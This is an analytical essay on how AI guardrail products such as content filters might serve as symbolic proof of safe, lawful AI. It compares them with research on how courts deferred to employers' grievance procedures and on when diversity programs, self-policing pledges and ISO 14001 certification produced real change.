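# AI guardrail products and the risk of symbolic compliance

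## What guardrail products are and why proof of compliance is hard

A guardrail product is ready-made software that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions against set rules, and blocks, changes or logs whatever breaks them. Companies usually use it in services built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, whose answers nobody can list in advance. For example, a bank can use it to stop its assistant from giving illegal investment advice, and a call center can use it to remove customers' personal details from transcripts. Both examples come from *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, part of the manual for a product sold by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm.

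Besides doing a technical job, guardrail software gives a company an answer when a regulator, a judge or a big customer asks what it did to make its AI safe. "We installed guardrails" is a real answer and easy to verify. The question is whether the people asking could come to accept it as sufficient, regardless of how well the software works.

### Four products

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails has six kinds of check. Content filters look for preset categories of harm: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct, and "prompt attacks" (attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions). The other five look for topics the customer forbids, banned words, personal data, answers that stray from the source documents, and answers that break a set of logical rules.

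Microsoft sells a comparable service inside Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Microsoft defines a guardrail there as "a named collection of controls". Each control specifies a risk, where to check for it, and how to respond. Controls can check the user's message and the final output. For AI agents that act through other software, they can also check the commands the agent sends to that software and the data that comes back. Classification models from Azure AI Content Safety, another Microsoft service, detect the risks.

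NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a free, open-source library. Developers write "rails" in configuration files, and NVIDIA says the library can "block, alter, or validate" what users send and what the model replies. Meta's Llama Guard 4 is a language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. It reads a conversation and returns either "safe" or "unsafe", and lists the categories violated if the conversation is unsafe. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* provides fourteen categories, which developers can rewrite. Developers also decide how their own program handles an "unsafe" result.

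### What a buyer still has to decide

A hypothetical firm runs a counseling app. Its chatbot uses a model rented from a cloud provider and talks with people about grief, stress and low mood at any hour of the night. The firm has a dozen employees and no safety researchers. It has bought a self-harm filter and says so on its website.

What the firm's guardrail covers depends on the product. Amazon has no preset category named self-harm, so the firm would have to describe the topic in its own words. Llama Guard has a self-harm category, but it covers content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" the act, so a reply that merely fails to help would pass.

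Microsoft's self-harm filter sorts text into four levels of severity: safe, low, medium and high. By default, it blocks anything rated medium or above, whether the user or the model wrote it. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide, and asks for advice. Microsoft gives almost exactly this message as its example of low severity, so the filter lets it through to the chatbot. That is surely right for a counseling app, but the user's safety then depends on the chatbot's reply. Wishes and fantasies about suicide count as medium. If a user confides one, the service rejects the request and returns an error, and the user sees some version of that error unless the firm has built something better. The definitions of both levels include "personal experiences" of self-harm, so it is hard to predict whether the filter will block a given confession.

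The firm can change the filter's threshold, but no setting will connect the user to a human counselor. A low threshold also blocks the plea for advice, while a high one lets through bullying that incites self-harm.

The names of the settings can also mislead. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "High" is the strictest strength, at which the filter removes even content that the classifier only weakly suspects. At Microsoft, a "High" threshold flags only the most severe content and passes the rest, yet Microsoft's own table labels it "most restrictive". An inspector who reads "violence filter: high" in a firm's paperwork can't tell how strict the filter is unless she knows the vendor, and if the vendor is Microsoft and she trusts the label, she will think the filter blocks more than it does.

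A filter can also be on without blocking anything. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes a choice between "Block" and "Detect (no action)". NVIDIA explains that a NeMo Guardrails configuration with no rails essentially forwards every request to the model. Microsoft is stricter and, for the models it sells directly, lets only approved customers turn the guardrails off. A product's configuration sets which categories are on, at what threshold, for which users, and what follows a detection, so two firms with the same product can have very different protection. Even a careful configuration misses some harmful messages and flags some harmless ones.

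Vendors hold the buyer responsible for the consequences of using their products. Under its responsible AI policy, AWS holds customers and their end users responsible for "all decisions made, advice given, actions taken" on the basis of its AI services. Read literally, that includes the distressed person on the counseling app. The policy also makes customers responsible for obeying the law, including the EU AI Act, the European Union's general statute on AI. Customers who use the services for consequential decisions, including those that affect someone's health or safety, must assess the risks and add human oversight and testing. A counseling app would struggle to argue that it is exempt. A court is not bound by a vendor's terms, however, and might divide the blame differently.

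The other vendors also don't claim that owning their product is enough. NVIDIA warns that its built-in guardrails "may or may not be suitable" for a given use. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters on eight languages and tells customers to do their own testing. Meta tuned Llama Guard 4 for English and leaves other languages to the developer. But a buyer, like the counseling firm, may have bought the product because it had nobody to do that testing.

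### The other meaning of "guardrails"

In politics, "guardrail" means any rule or limit on AI, rather than a content filter. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes American lawmakers calling for "legislative guardrails" and President Donald Trump replying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The Australian Department of Industry's *The 10 guardrails* lists duties for organizations, beginning with a published process for accountability, an overall owner for AI use and a procedure for managing risk. The department published a simplified guide with six "essential practices" in October 2025. That December, the Australian government also moved away from the "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk AI that it had been exploring, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

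The double meaning of "guardrails" can mislead people even when everyone is honest. Suppose a board asks whether the company has "the guardrails the government wants", and the engineering department says yes, it turned Guardrails on in March. The board still doesn't know whether the company has met its duties, because the engineers were describing a software feature.

### Why authorities look for visible signs

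Suppose a law required the counseling app to protect users at risk of suicide. An official would struggle to check whether it did, because the conversations are private and serious failures make up a small share of them. If the chatbot mishandles one conversation in 10,000, an inspector who reads 1,000 at random has about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, even though an app with half a million conversations a year would mishandle 50 of them. A year without a reported death may reflect a good filter, luck, or families who never learned that the app was involved.

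There is also no agreed test of whether a guardrail works. NVIDIA, which supplies a safety tool, calls the evaluation of safety in conversational applications "still an open research question". Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, explains part of the difficulty with an imaginary AI agent that buys supplies for a company. One rule requires a human to approve any purchase above 5,000 euros. Software can check this before the money moves and keep a record. Another rule requires the agent to rank suppliers fairly, but someone has to judge what was fair, often after the event. A rule to respond well to a person in despair also requires this kind of judgment.

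Officials know even less about the newest technology. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders, complaining that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what advanced models can do or whether companies keep their safety commitments. The signatories wanted stronger law, which gave them reason to describe the situation as bleak, and they were concerned with the largest developers, not counseling apps. But an official who oversees small apps has the same problem on a smaller scale.

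Checking whether a filter exists is easy by comparison. Microsoft publishes a script of a few lines that sends a prompt that should trigger the filter, then looks for the error code. The test takes seconds and shows only whether the filter is on.

Officials have a reason to prefer this second sort of evidence. A fire inspector counts extinguishers because nobody can set the building on fire to test it, and the count is useful because an extinguisher of a known type puts out a known size of fire. With guardrail products, the link between the visible product and the protection is much looser. It depends on the configuration, which the inspected firm chooses, and on how well the product's categories match the app's actual dangers. Koch makes the related point that a company can satisfy a governance framework while the AI agent it runs lacks meaningful controls, and adds, drawing on other research,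 that proof that a guardrail ran is not proof of safety. Koch's paper is a design proposal and reports no experiment, but the Microsoft script is enough to show this gap.

### Show and substance

In the sociology of law, a compliance structure is a visible policy, office, procedure or tool that an organization sets up in response to law. The counseling app's filter and the safety page on its website are both examples. Substantive compliance means achieving the result or protection that the law aims at, which for the app means that users at risk get a decent answer and find their way to help. Symbolic compliance means having compliance structures, which signal respect for the law, without achieving what the law aims at.

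Symbolic compliance can be sincere. The counseling firm's founders may believe every word on their safety page. Writing about civil rights in American workplaces, the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in *Legal Endogeneity and the Limits of Equal Opportunity* (2004) that where a law is broad and ambiguous, organizations work out among themselves what compliance looks like, and can end up complying symbolically "without much substantive change". In her account, this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

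Decoupling is a gap between an organization's formal structures and what it does in practice. The idea goes back to a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan on formal structure as "myth and ceremony". They argued that organizations adopt many of their structures because society expects a proper organization to have them. When those structures interfere with daily work, organizations keep both but let them diverge. For example, the counseling app's operator might promise in writing that a person reviews every flagged conversation within an hour, but have no reviewers working at night.

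Decoupling and symbolic compliance often occur together, but they are different failures. The firm could staff the night shift and review every flag on time, as its policy promises, while the filter keeps missing users who hint at suicide without naming it. The firm's practice would match its policy, so there would be no decoupling, but those users would still get no protection. An auditor who checked only whether the firm follows its own procedures would pass it.

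### Three questions in one

The question of whether owning a guardrail product could come to count as proof of safe and lawful AI combines three questions, which may have different answers.

A firm could adopt a guardrail product for show. The evidence would be inside the firm, in whether anyone there deliberately chose the filter's threshold, tested the filter on the kind of text the firm's users write, or read the logs after the purchase. Motive is hard to establish and may not matter much, because a default setting that nobody has checked since installation gives users the same protection whether the firm was cynical or busy.

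Statutes, court decisions, enforcement cases and audit reports provide evidence on whether authorities could accept a guardrail product as enough to show compliance. This evidence can point the other way from the evidence about firms. For example, authorities might give a sincere firm more credit than its filter's performance justifies, or ask a cynical firm for test results.

Guardrail products might also change what people mean by "responsible AI", which would be their deepest effect and the hardest to detect. Vendors market them in those terms. AWS's sales page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, presents the product as a "responsible AI capability", and Microsoft's *Foundry Safety* invites customers to set severity thresholds and "adhere to your responsible AI policies". Advertising is weak evidence of what anyone besides the advertiser thinks, and Amazon's own policy requires much more than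 a filter, including oversight and testing. But a small firm may well learn what responsible AI consists of from the product's settings, which let it choose thresholds for hate, violence, sexual content and perhaps self-harm but don't address whether a chatbot should be counseling suicidal people at all.

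## How employers' procedures became evidence of fair treatment in court

American employers once learned what fair treatment meant in a similar way, from the policies and procedures that advisers offered them. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination at work on grounds such as race and sex. Seron (2018), reviewing Lauren Edelman's book *Working Law*, points out that the act did not define discrimination or settle what evidence an employee needs to prove it. Employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, handbooks and complaint procedures. No federal law on job discrimination explicitly required any of these, according to *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015). Yet by 1999, judges in about a third of federal opinions on the subject were treating such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

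### From a vague law to a judge's inference

Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations a law regulates shape what it means. In the 2004 essay, Edelman argued that companies help decide what the law requires, because judges base their idea of a law-abiding employer on what employers commonly do. The more familiar view is that legislators and judges decide what the law requires, and companies then obey it or break it. Edelman (2016) developed the theory in the book *Working Law*, which follows civil rights law from the professions that interpret it into the workplace and back to court.

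The grievance procedure, which lets an employee complain to the company and ask for a hearing, illustrates the steps.

A ban on discrimination doesn't specify how a manager should choose among four candidates for a promotion or handle a complaint about a supervisor. Managers hear about the law from personnel staff, company lawyers, consultants, and insurers that sell cover against employees' lawsuits, and few consult the statute. Edelman argued that lawyers and consultants often stress or even exaggerate the legal danger, partly because they see protecting the company as their job and partly because they sell the protection. Seron reports that writers in the professional literature Edelman analyzed for the book describe the law as "hostile, volatile, uncertain" and constantly changing.

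The advisers recommend a grievance procedure, and employers adopt it largely because other respectable employers have one. Many such structures began inside the federal government. According to Seron, government contractors and universities copied them, and other private employers followed. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, had already studied how formal protections spread to nonunion employees. Neither government mandates nor union demands explained the change, so Edelman traced it to employers' "legal environment", which includes the law and shared ideas about what compliance looks like.

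A company's internal procedure changes what a complaint is about, because the office that hears it also has to keep the workplace running and keep the company out of court. If a woman reports that her supervisor blocks women's promotions, the office may treat the matter as a personality clash and move her to another team. She might be happy with that, but nobody has decided whether the supervisor broke the law. Edelman calls this the managerialization of law, in which legal rights turn into problems of good management. The goal of the law can change in the same way. Krieger and colleagues note that when companies began to talk about diversity instead of discrimination, the new category was broad enough to include diversity of dress.

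The procedure then influences which disputes reach a judge. An employee who complained internally and lost may conclude that she has no case, and a lawyer may tell an employee who never complained that her silence weakens her claim. People also tend to see such structures as signs of fairness. Krieger and colleagues describe experiments by Cheryl Kaiser and others, published in 2013, in which white and male participants read about imaginary organizations. The participants considered organizations with diversity programs fair to women and minorities, even when they also read evidence that those groups had fared badly there.

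When a dispute reaches court, the employer's lawyers present the grievance procedure as a sign of good faith. Most federal judges have held leadership positions in organizations and represented large ones as lawyers, so the procedure looks familiar to them and they share a manager's idea of good practice. If a judge accepts the procedure as evidence of fairness, lawyers and consultants can tell their clients that it works, and more employers adopt it. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights* (2018), another review of the book, Dobbin concludes that these measures persist because of "evidence that they work in court", whether or not they promote equal opportunity. Some do promote it, and Edelman acknowledged that the same process can bring real change by altering managers' ideas of how to run a company well.

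The timing fits Edelman's theory. Dobbin and Kalev (2020), writing in the *Harvard Business Review*, report that by 1997, 95 percent of American companies had grievance procedures for harassment and 75 percent had mandatory training for all employees. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled in two cases that companies could use such measures to protect themselves from liability, so most employers had adopted them before the Court approved them. This does not prove that the Court got the idea from employers, because both could have followed guidance on harassment that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination laws, had issued. But in Edelman's theory regulators are subject to the same influence, so the agency's guidance may itself have reflected what employers were doing.

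### Reference, relevance and deference

Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, tested the last step of the theory on judges' written opinions. They distinguished three stages. Reference means the judge mentions a structure, for instance by listing the company's grievance procedure among the facts. Relevance means the judge thinks the structure bears on whether discrimination occurred. Deference means the judge infers from the structure that the employer did not discriminate, without examining whether the structure is adequate.

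A lawsuit against the counseling app could go through the same stages. A judge might mention the self-harm filter when describing the product, then treat it as relevant to whether the firm took reasonable care. Deference would begin if the judge concluded from the filter's existence that the firm took reasonable care, without asking which messages the filter let through.

Dobbin describes three stages in how judges treated grievance procedures. At first, judges mentioned them in occasional decisions. Later, some considered them relevant but not enough to clear the employer. After the 1998 rulings, Dobbin says, a judge could ignore evidence of widespread harassment, look for a procedure and "check the box".

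A judge can treat a structure as relevant without deferring to it. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a woman said that her employer had refused her a promotion because of her sex. The company cited its rule against employing relatives, since her husband also worked there. The court examined the rule and how the company had used it. Promoting her would not have broken the rule, the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there, and nobody had mentioned it to her until she complained, so she won. Employers can also win without deference. In *Schartz v. Unified School District No. 512* (1997), a teacher said that the district had forced him out because of his age. The court ruled for the district after checking that it had followed its disciplinary steps.

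Krieger and colleagues counted an opinion as deferential if the judge relied on a structure without considering whether it was adequate. *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984) is their example. A hospital dismissed a man in what it called a reduction in force, and he sued for race discrimination. The appeals court counted his failure to use the grievance procedure against him, although the personnel director had told him that using it would be "useless". It also accepted the reduction in force as genuine, although he was the only person to lose his job.

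They also included opinions in which the judge called a structure adequate while reciting facts that showed otherwise. Identifying these opinions required more judgment, so two coders had to agree independently that each one contained strong evidence of a defect. Excluding these opinions made little difference to the results.

Finally, they included opinions in which the judge acknowledged a defect and relied on the structure anyway, as in *Leopold v. Baccarat*, which a federal court in New York decided in 2000. An employee said her supervisor had harassed her, and the company pointed to its anti-harassment policy and complaint procedure. The policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in her case was the alleged harasser. It also did not promise to protect complainants from retaliation. She testified that she and several coworkers had been too afraid to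 use it, and she pointed out that it fell short of the EEOC's guidelines. The judge replied that the guidelines were not binding and dismissed the testimony about fear as "conclusory allegations". The judge wrote that "the law is very clear that any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the company without a trial.

A complaint procedure that sends the victim to the harasser fails in the situation it exists for. So serious a defect weakens the defence that the judge applied a standard of reasonableness, which a policy can meet without being perfect. The case is limited as evidence because it came a year after the period that the researchers sampled, so it illustrates their definition but is not part of their data. It was also a harassment case, and the Supreme Court had already told judges to consider such procedures in harassment cases.

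### How often judges deferred

The 2011 and 2015 articles use the same 1,024 opinions, so any flaw in the coding would affect both. The researchers searched Westlaw, a commercial database that aims to include every federal decision, for rulings from 1965 to 1999 under five civil rights statutes. They found 34,578 opinions from district courts, where federal cases usually begin, and 16,604 from circuit courts, which hear appeals. They sorted each set by date and took every fiftieth opinion. If one did not decide the merits of a job discrimination claim, they took the next one that did. They left out the Supreme Court because it decided few such cases and its rulings affected later ones. They also left out disability cases because the duty to accommodate disabled employees made deference hard to measure in the same way.

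Law students coded every opinion. Each had taken a course on employment discrimination and had trained in the coding for at least 100 hours. They recorded how judges treated 45 types of structure. Besides policies against discrimination, these included general personnel rules, such as disciplinary systems with warnings before dismissal, and business practices, such as layoff plans.

Krieger and colleagues found that in the 1970s and 1980s, 20 to 30 percent of district court opinions deferred to at least one structure. By 1999, over 35 percent did. In the circuit courts, they found no deference before 1980, but by the mid-1990s almost 30 percent of opinions deferred. These figures are seven-year moving averages. The average opinion in the sample dates from 1990, so the finding of no deference in circuit courts before 1980 probably rests on a few dozen opinions at most.

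Employers also had more structures to show a judge in 1999 than in 1970. The rising percentages could therefore mean that judges became more willing to accept a grievance procedure, or that more employers brought one to court. Legal endogeneity predicts both. When Edelman and colleagues analyzed individual structures instead of whole opinions, they still found that relevance and deference increased over time, which suggests that judges' attitudes did change. For the book, Edelman used opinions up to 2014, and Seron reports the same movement from reference to relevance to deference.

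The coding could overstate deference in some opinions and understate it in others. The students could see only what a judge wrote, so they would count a judge as deferring if he had considered a procedure carefully but left that out of the opinion, or if he said nothing about a procedure's defects because the employee's lawyer had never raised them. But even a minimal analysis of a procedure kept it out of the count, which is why Krieger and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound.

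Edelman and colleagues found that deference was most likely when the employee lacked clout and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly. The main example is a disparate treatment claim, in which the employee must show that the employer meant to discriminate. The judge has to infer the motive from circumstances, and a formal evaluation system seems to count in the employer's favor. Judges deferred more often in these cases than in cases about a hostile work environment, meaning harassment that makes the job abusive, even though the Supreme Court has made complaint procedures formally relevant only to harassment. This difference is a little less surprising because the Court's rulings came in 1998, after most of the sampled opinions were written. Officials face the same general problem with guardrail products when they have to judge something they cannot observe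 directly.

### What deference was worth to an employer

In their 2015 article, Krieger and colleagues tested whether deference was associated with employees' chances of winning. They used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how each of several factors is related to the odds of an outcome, in this case the employee winning at least a partial victory. Employees did so in 43 percent of the opinions. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 25 percent chance means odds of one third. The model accounted for the employee's sex, race and occupation, any backing from the government or a public interest group, the type of court, the stage of the case, the legal theory and the year.

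The coefficient for each structure that a judge deferred to is -1.10. Coefficients in this kind of model are logarithms, and raising e (about 2.718) to the power of -1.10 gives 0.33. Each act of deference was therefore associated with odds about one-third as high for the employee. The table shows the three main results converted in this way and applied to an employee who would otherwise have an even chance.

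| How the judge treated one structure | Coefficient (standard error) | Employee's odds multiplied by | An even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred to it | -1.10 (0.16) | 0.33 | 25% |
| Examined it and found it adequate | -1.19 (0.25) | 0.30 | 23% |
| Examined it and found it inadequate | 4.23 (0.63) | 69 | 99% |

Deference was almost as bad for the employee (-1.10) as a finding that the procedure was sound (-1.19). The difference is much smaller than the margin of error on either number, so the data give no evidence that an employer gained anything extra when a judge examined its procedure and approved it. Judges also deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and found adequate, an average of 0.40 per opinion against 0.22. The effects add up across structures, so in this model an employee with an even chance of winning who met deference to two structures would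 be left with a chance of about 10 percent.

The very large number in the last row partly restates the outcome, because a judge who finds that an employer's procedure was biased or broken has often come close to deciding the case. It still shows that an employer with a poor procedure was at much greater risk of losing when the judge examined the procedure than when the judge deferred to it.

### Whether the judges had already decided

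Deference may have had no influence on who won. A judge might decide that the employee has a weak case and then mention the grievance procedure to make the opinion look more solid. The researchers would find the same association between deference and employer victories even though the procedure had not affected the outcome.

Krieger and colleagues address this possibility in two ways. First, they controlled for each judge's ideology, which they estimated from the voting records of the president and senators involved in the judge's appointment. If conservative judges were citing procedures as an excuse to rule against employees, this control should have shrunk the apparent effect of deference, but the coefficient barely moved, from -1.10 to -1.11. Second, they compared opinions by the same judge. The association still held, so it doesn't come from some judges being both friendlier to employers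 and more inclined to cite handbooks.

Deference even seemed to matter more when the judge was liberal. On a scale from -1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative, their model implies that one act of deference cut the employee's odds of winning by about four fifths before a judge at -0.5, and by about half before a judge at +0.5. They suggest this is because liberal judges are more impressed by the trappings of due process. This result is less secure than the main one because it only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and fails it in the smaller set of cases they use for their other reply.

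That reply relies on a rule of procedure. An employer can ask for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial, and a judge who considers the request may not draw inferences against the employee. To defer in a disparate treatment case, a judge must draw such an inference, namely that this employer was fair because it has formal procedures and employers with formal procedures are fair. Krieger and colleagues reason that a judge looking for a respectable justification would be unlikely to choose one that the Supreme Court forbids. If deference were mainly a conscious strategy, it should be rare in these cases or unrelated to who wins. They ran the model on the 450 opinions of this type and got a coefficient of -1.18, about the same as before. They conclude that judges often do not notice they are drawing an inference, because the procedure itself makes them think of a rational and fair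 employer.

Both replies are evidence against the idea that judges cynically use procedures as cover, but they don't rule out honest judges ruling on weak cases. The model includes many facts about the employee and the court but doesn't measure how good the evidence was. If employers usually win when the employee's case is weak, and judges tend to mention the employer's procedures when they explain why it is weak, the association would appear among liberal and conservative judges alike, and in summary judgments too. Comparing rulings by the same judge doesn't help, since every judge gets both strong and weak cases. Krieger and colleagues accept that we cannot tell from written opinions whether deference caused the ruling or followed from it.

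The data also cannot show how many of the winning employers had discriminated. The students recorded whether a judge examined a procedure, but nobody checked whether the procedure worked. Some of the procedures that judges accepted without examining may have been good. Edelman notes in the 2004 essay that organizations that often go to court can settle their weak cases and fight the strong ones, so an employer with a plainly broken procedure would have had a motive to settle before a judge could write about it. Krieger and colleagues expect the missing cases to bias their results in the other direction, because structures can also discourage employees with good claims from suing.

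They argue that the direction of cause doesn't matter much for the theory. Employers and their lawyers read the opinions, see that companies with procedures win, and conclude that a procedure will protect them, even if the procedures didn't affect the judges' decisions. This is a good defense of legal endogeneity as an account of how ideas about compliance spread. It gives less support to the claim that deference helps employers win, because if the procedures didn't affect the decisions, the same employees would have lost without them.

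### Krawiec's conditions and AI

Dobbin mentions research that applies legal endogeneity outside employment, to insider trading, prison rape and restaurant hygiene, and gives an example from accounting. After Enron and other companies collapsed around 2000, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to hold executives responsible for fraud. Companies proposed ethics codes and regulators endorsed them, but the companies left the drafting to consultants, who supplied generic guidelines with no real force. Like those guidelines, an AI filter left on its default settings isn't tailored to the company using it.

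Other regulated fields need not go the same way. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a commentary on the theory, lists open questions, including why some symbols of compliance take hold and others don't, and whether legal reform can limit the process. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), which Krieger and colleagues cite, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec offers a more usable test, with three conditions for cosmetic compliance: the law is ambiguous, there is no clear measure of the outcome, and legal intermediaries stand between the law and the companies it governs.

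Only some rules for AI meet the condition of ambiguity. A duty to take reasonable care of users in distress leaves at least as much room for interpretation as a ban on discrimination, but a rule that a human must approve any purchase above 5,000 euros, as in Koch's purchasing-agent example, leaves very little. Deference is a danger mainly with vague duties, and a company may be tempted to meet these with features suited to precise rules.

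AI companies have lawyers and consultants as intermediaries, as employers did, but they also have software vendors. A consultant who recommended a grievance procedure left the employer to write and run it. The vendor of a guardrail product supplies the structure itself, so one company's choice of categories can reach thousands of customers at once. Vendors do warn buyers that the product is not enough, which is more than Edelman's account would lead one to expect from people selling protection. Judges knew personnel policies from their own careers, but few have ever set the threshold on a content filter. That unfamiliarity could lead them to ask for expert evidence or to accept the product's name as sufficient.

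The lack of an outcome measure is the condition that fits AI least well. No test can show a judge what motivated an employer, and nobody can rerun a promotion decision with a different candidate to see what happens. But a tester can rerun a filter many times, for example by sending it 1,000 messages from people who hint at suicide, and measure its miss rate, the share of harmful messages it fails to catch. The condition still holds in practice for now because there is no agreed test, but testers could develop one.

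Numbers alone would not stop courts from deferring to a firm's procedures. Dobbin complains that in employment cases, courts accept a company's diversity training and annual performance ratings even where it promotes men at twice the rate of women. Judges had some excuse, since unequal promotion rates do not by themselves prove intent to discriminate. A miss rate is closer to what a court would need to know about the counseling app, because it measures how often the protection fails. But it would not settle whether the firm had been careless, and the firm holds the most useful test messages, which are the ones the app's own users wrote.

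## When compliance structures change what organizations do

Some compliance structures work. Even Krieger and colleagues, who criticize judges for trusting employers' procedures, accept that a structure is effective when it sets tangible goals and someone holds the organization to them. Their example is an agreement in which a government contractor commits to goals and a timetable for hiring or promoting women and minorities. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* leaves open when symbolic structures in general might be effective. Studies of workplaces, factories and a school answer part of that question. If structures of a given kind usually work, a judge who credits one without examining it will be wrong less often, and deference will do less harm.

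### Which diversity programs were followed by change

In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Larger employers must report to the EEOC every year how many people of each race and sex they employ in nine broad types of job. The researchers combined these reports with interviews in which a personnel manager at each workplace said which of seven diversity programs it had used and when each began. They then checked whether the racial and gender mix of managers changed after a program started. They compared each workplace with itself over time, so that a company's long-standing support for equality would not be mistaken for the effect of a program. They also adjusted for national trends and for changes in each workplace's size, workforce and labor market.

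Three of the programs made someone responsible for diversity. Under an affirmative action plan, the employer reviews its workforce every year, sets goals and timetables, and names an officer to pursue them. A diversity committee brings people from different departments together to find problems and monitor progress. Some employers also appointed full-time diversity staff. The other four programs targeted individuals: training for managers, performance reviews that rated managers on diversity, and networking and mentoring for women and minorities.

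The table converts the researchers' coefficients into changes in the odds that a manager belongs to each group. A dash means the result was too small to distinguish from chance.

| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | – | -6% | – |
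| Diversity evaluations | +6% | – | -8% |
| Networking | +8% | – | -9% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |

These are relative changes, and some of the starting points were very low. On average, a committee raised black women's share of management jobs from 1.4 to 1.8 percent, and white women's from 23 to 26 percent. "Management" covers every job above first-line supervisor, so the data can't show whether anyone reached the top jobs.

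Diversity training was more common than the programs that worked best. By 2002, 39 percent of the workplaces had training, but only 19 percent had a diversity committee and 11 percent had full-time diversity staff. General personnel rules, which judges have often taken as a sign of fairness, did no better than training. With each additional formal policy, such as written job descriptions or a pay-grade system, the odds of black women and black men being in management fell by about 1.5 percent.

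Putting someone in charge also seems to have made other programs more useful. In workplaces where nobody was responsible for diversity, mentoring made no measurable difference to black women. Where there was a plan, a committee or diversity staff, mentoring was associated with about 35 percent higher odds for black women. (The coefficients, -0.04 for mentoring alone and 0.34 for the combination, add up to 0.30, and e to the power of 0.30 is 1.35.) The results of training also differed between federal contractors, who must follow affirmative action rules, and other employers. After training, white women's odds rose 11 percent among contractors and fell 9 percent elsewhere. Kalev and colleagues think this is because contractors usually make someone responsible for compliance.

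Winning a government contract made an employer subject to the rules but had no positive effect of its own on the mix of managers. After federal officials reviewed a contractor's compliance, however, the odds of being a manager rose by about 8 percent for white women and black men. After a discrimination lawsuit, the odds rose by 15 percent for white women and by much less for black women and black men.

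The main doubt about these results is that employers chose their own programs. A chief executive who had just decided to promote more women might also set up a committee that year, and the committee would seem to have caused the promotions. Kalev and colleagues tested for hidden causes already present two or three years before each program began, and their results barely changed. The results also held when they looked only at workplaces that adopted the program at some point. A hidden cause could still explain the results, but it would have to begin at about the same time as the program.

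A judge might not care whether the committee or the chief executive produced the better results. If employers with committees usually have better results, a committee is some evidence of a fair employer either way. But that holds only while employers have little to gain from setting up a committee for show. Once courts reward committees, employers less determined to be fair will set them up too, and the evidence will become weaker.

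### Promises to self-police

A company that promises to find and report its own violations has also adopted a visible structure. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act kept such promises. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when the plants had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to do so.

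Short and Toffel explain why surveillance helped and threats did not by arguing that self-regulation draws on an organization's own sense that it ought to obey the law. A manager may feel bound by a voluntary promise but make one under threat only to end the threat. It is also possible that the plants that volunteered already meant to comply. Either way, a promise made under pressure is weaker evidence of good conduct than a voluntary one. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

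Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* examined pollution as well as commitments to self-policing. On average, plants that made these commitments later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators began to scrutinize them less. The study found strong evidence of both effects at plants with clean records but no such evidence at plants with worse records.

The regulators therefore seem to have given credit mainly to plants that had earned it, which is better than many judges did with grievance procedures. The regulators had an advantage, since they could look up a plant's past violations before deciding how far to trust its promise. But if close surveillance is part of what makes plants keep their promises, rewarding a promise with fewer inspections may make a plant less likely to keep it.

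### Plants that used a standard and plants that held a certificate

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing an organization's environmental effects. An outside body certifies that the organization has a suitable management system. The standard covers process and sets no pollution targets, and certified firms don't have to publish their environmental results. Researchers had disagreed about whether certification made plants cleaner. *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?* (Yin and Schmeidler, 2008) suggests they disagreed because their studies had lumped together plants that used the standard and plants that only held the certificate.

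Of 3,196 American certificate holders surveyed, 356 gave usable responses, about one in nine. Environmental managers rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much managers and employees had helped design the system and how fully it had become part of the plant's routine. About 40 percent of the plants scored 4 or higher. Another 11 percent admitted to little or no effort, even though respondents had good reason to praise a system they ran.

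Plants that used the standard in their daily work reported more improvement in areas such as waste, spills and fines. In the statistical model, a plant at the median for improvement would rise to the 70th percentile if its daily-use score rose from 2 to 4. Measuring progress toward specific goals seemed to matter even more. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.30 more points of reported improvement, compared with 0.20 for daily use. One manager complained that the certificate was "too easy to get with little real accountability".

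This is weaker evidence than the study of diversity programs, because the same manager rated both the plant's effort and its results, and an enthusiast would tend to rate both highly. Yin and Schmeidler ran a statistical check for this problem and found no sign of it. But they measured goal-setting by asking how far certification had improved it, so a manager who credited certification with better goals would probably credit it with less waste too. They had wanted to use official figures on toxic releases instead, but most respondents left out the identification number needed to look them up.

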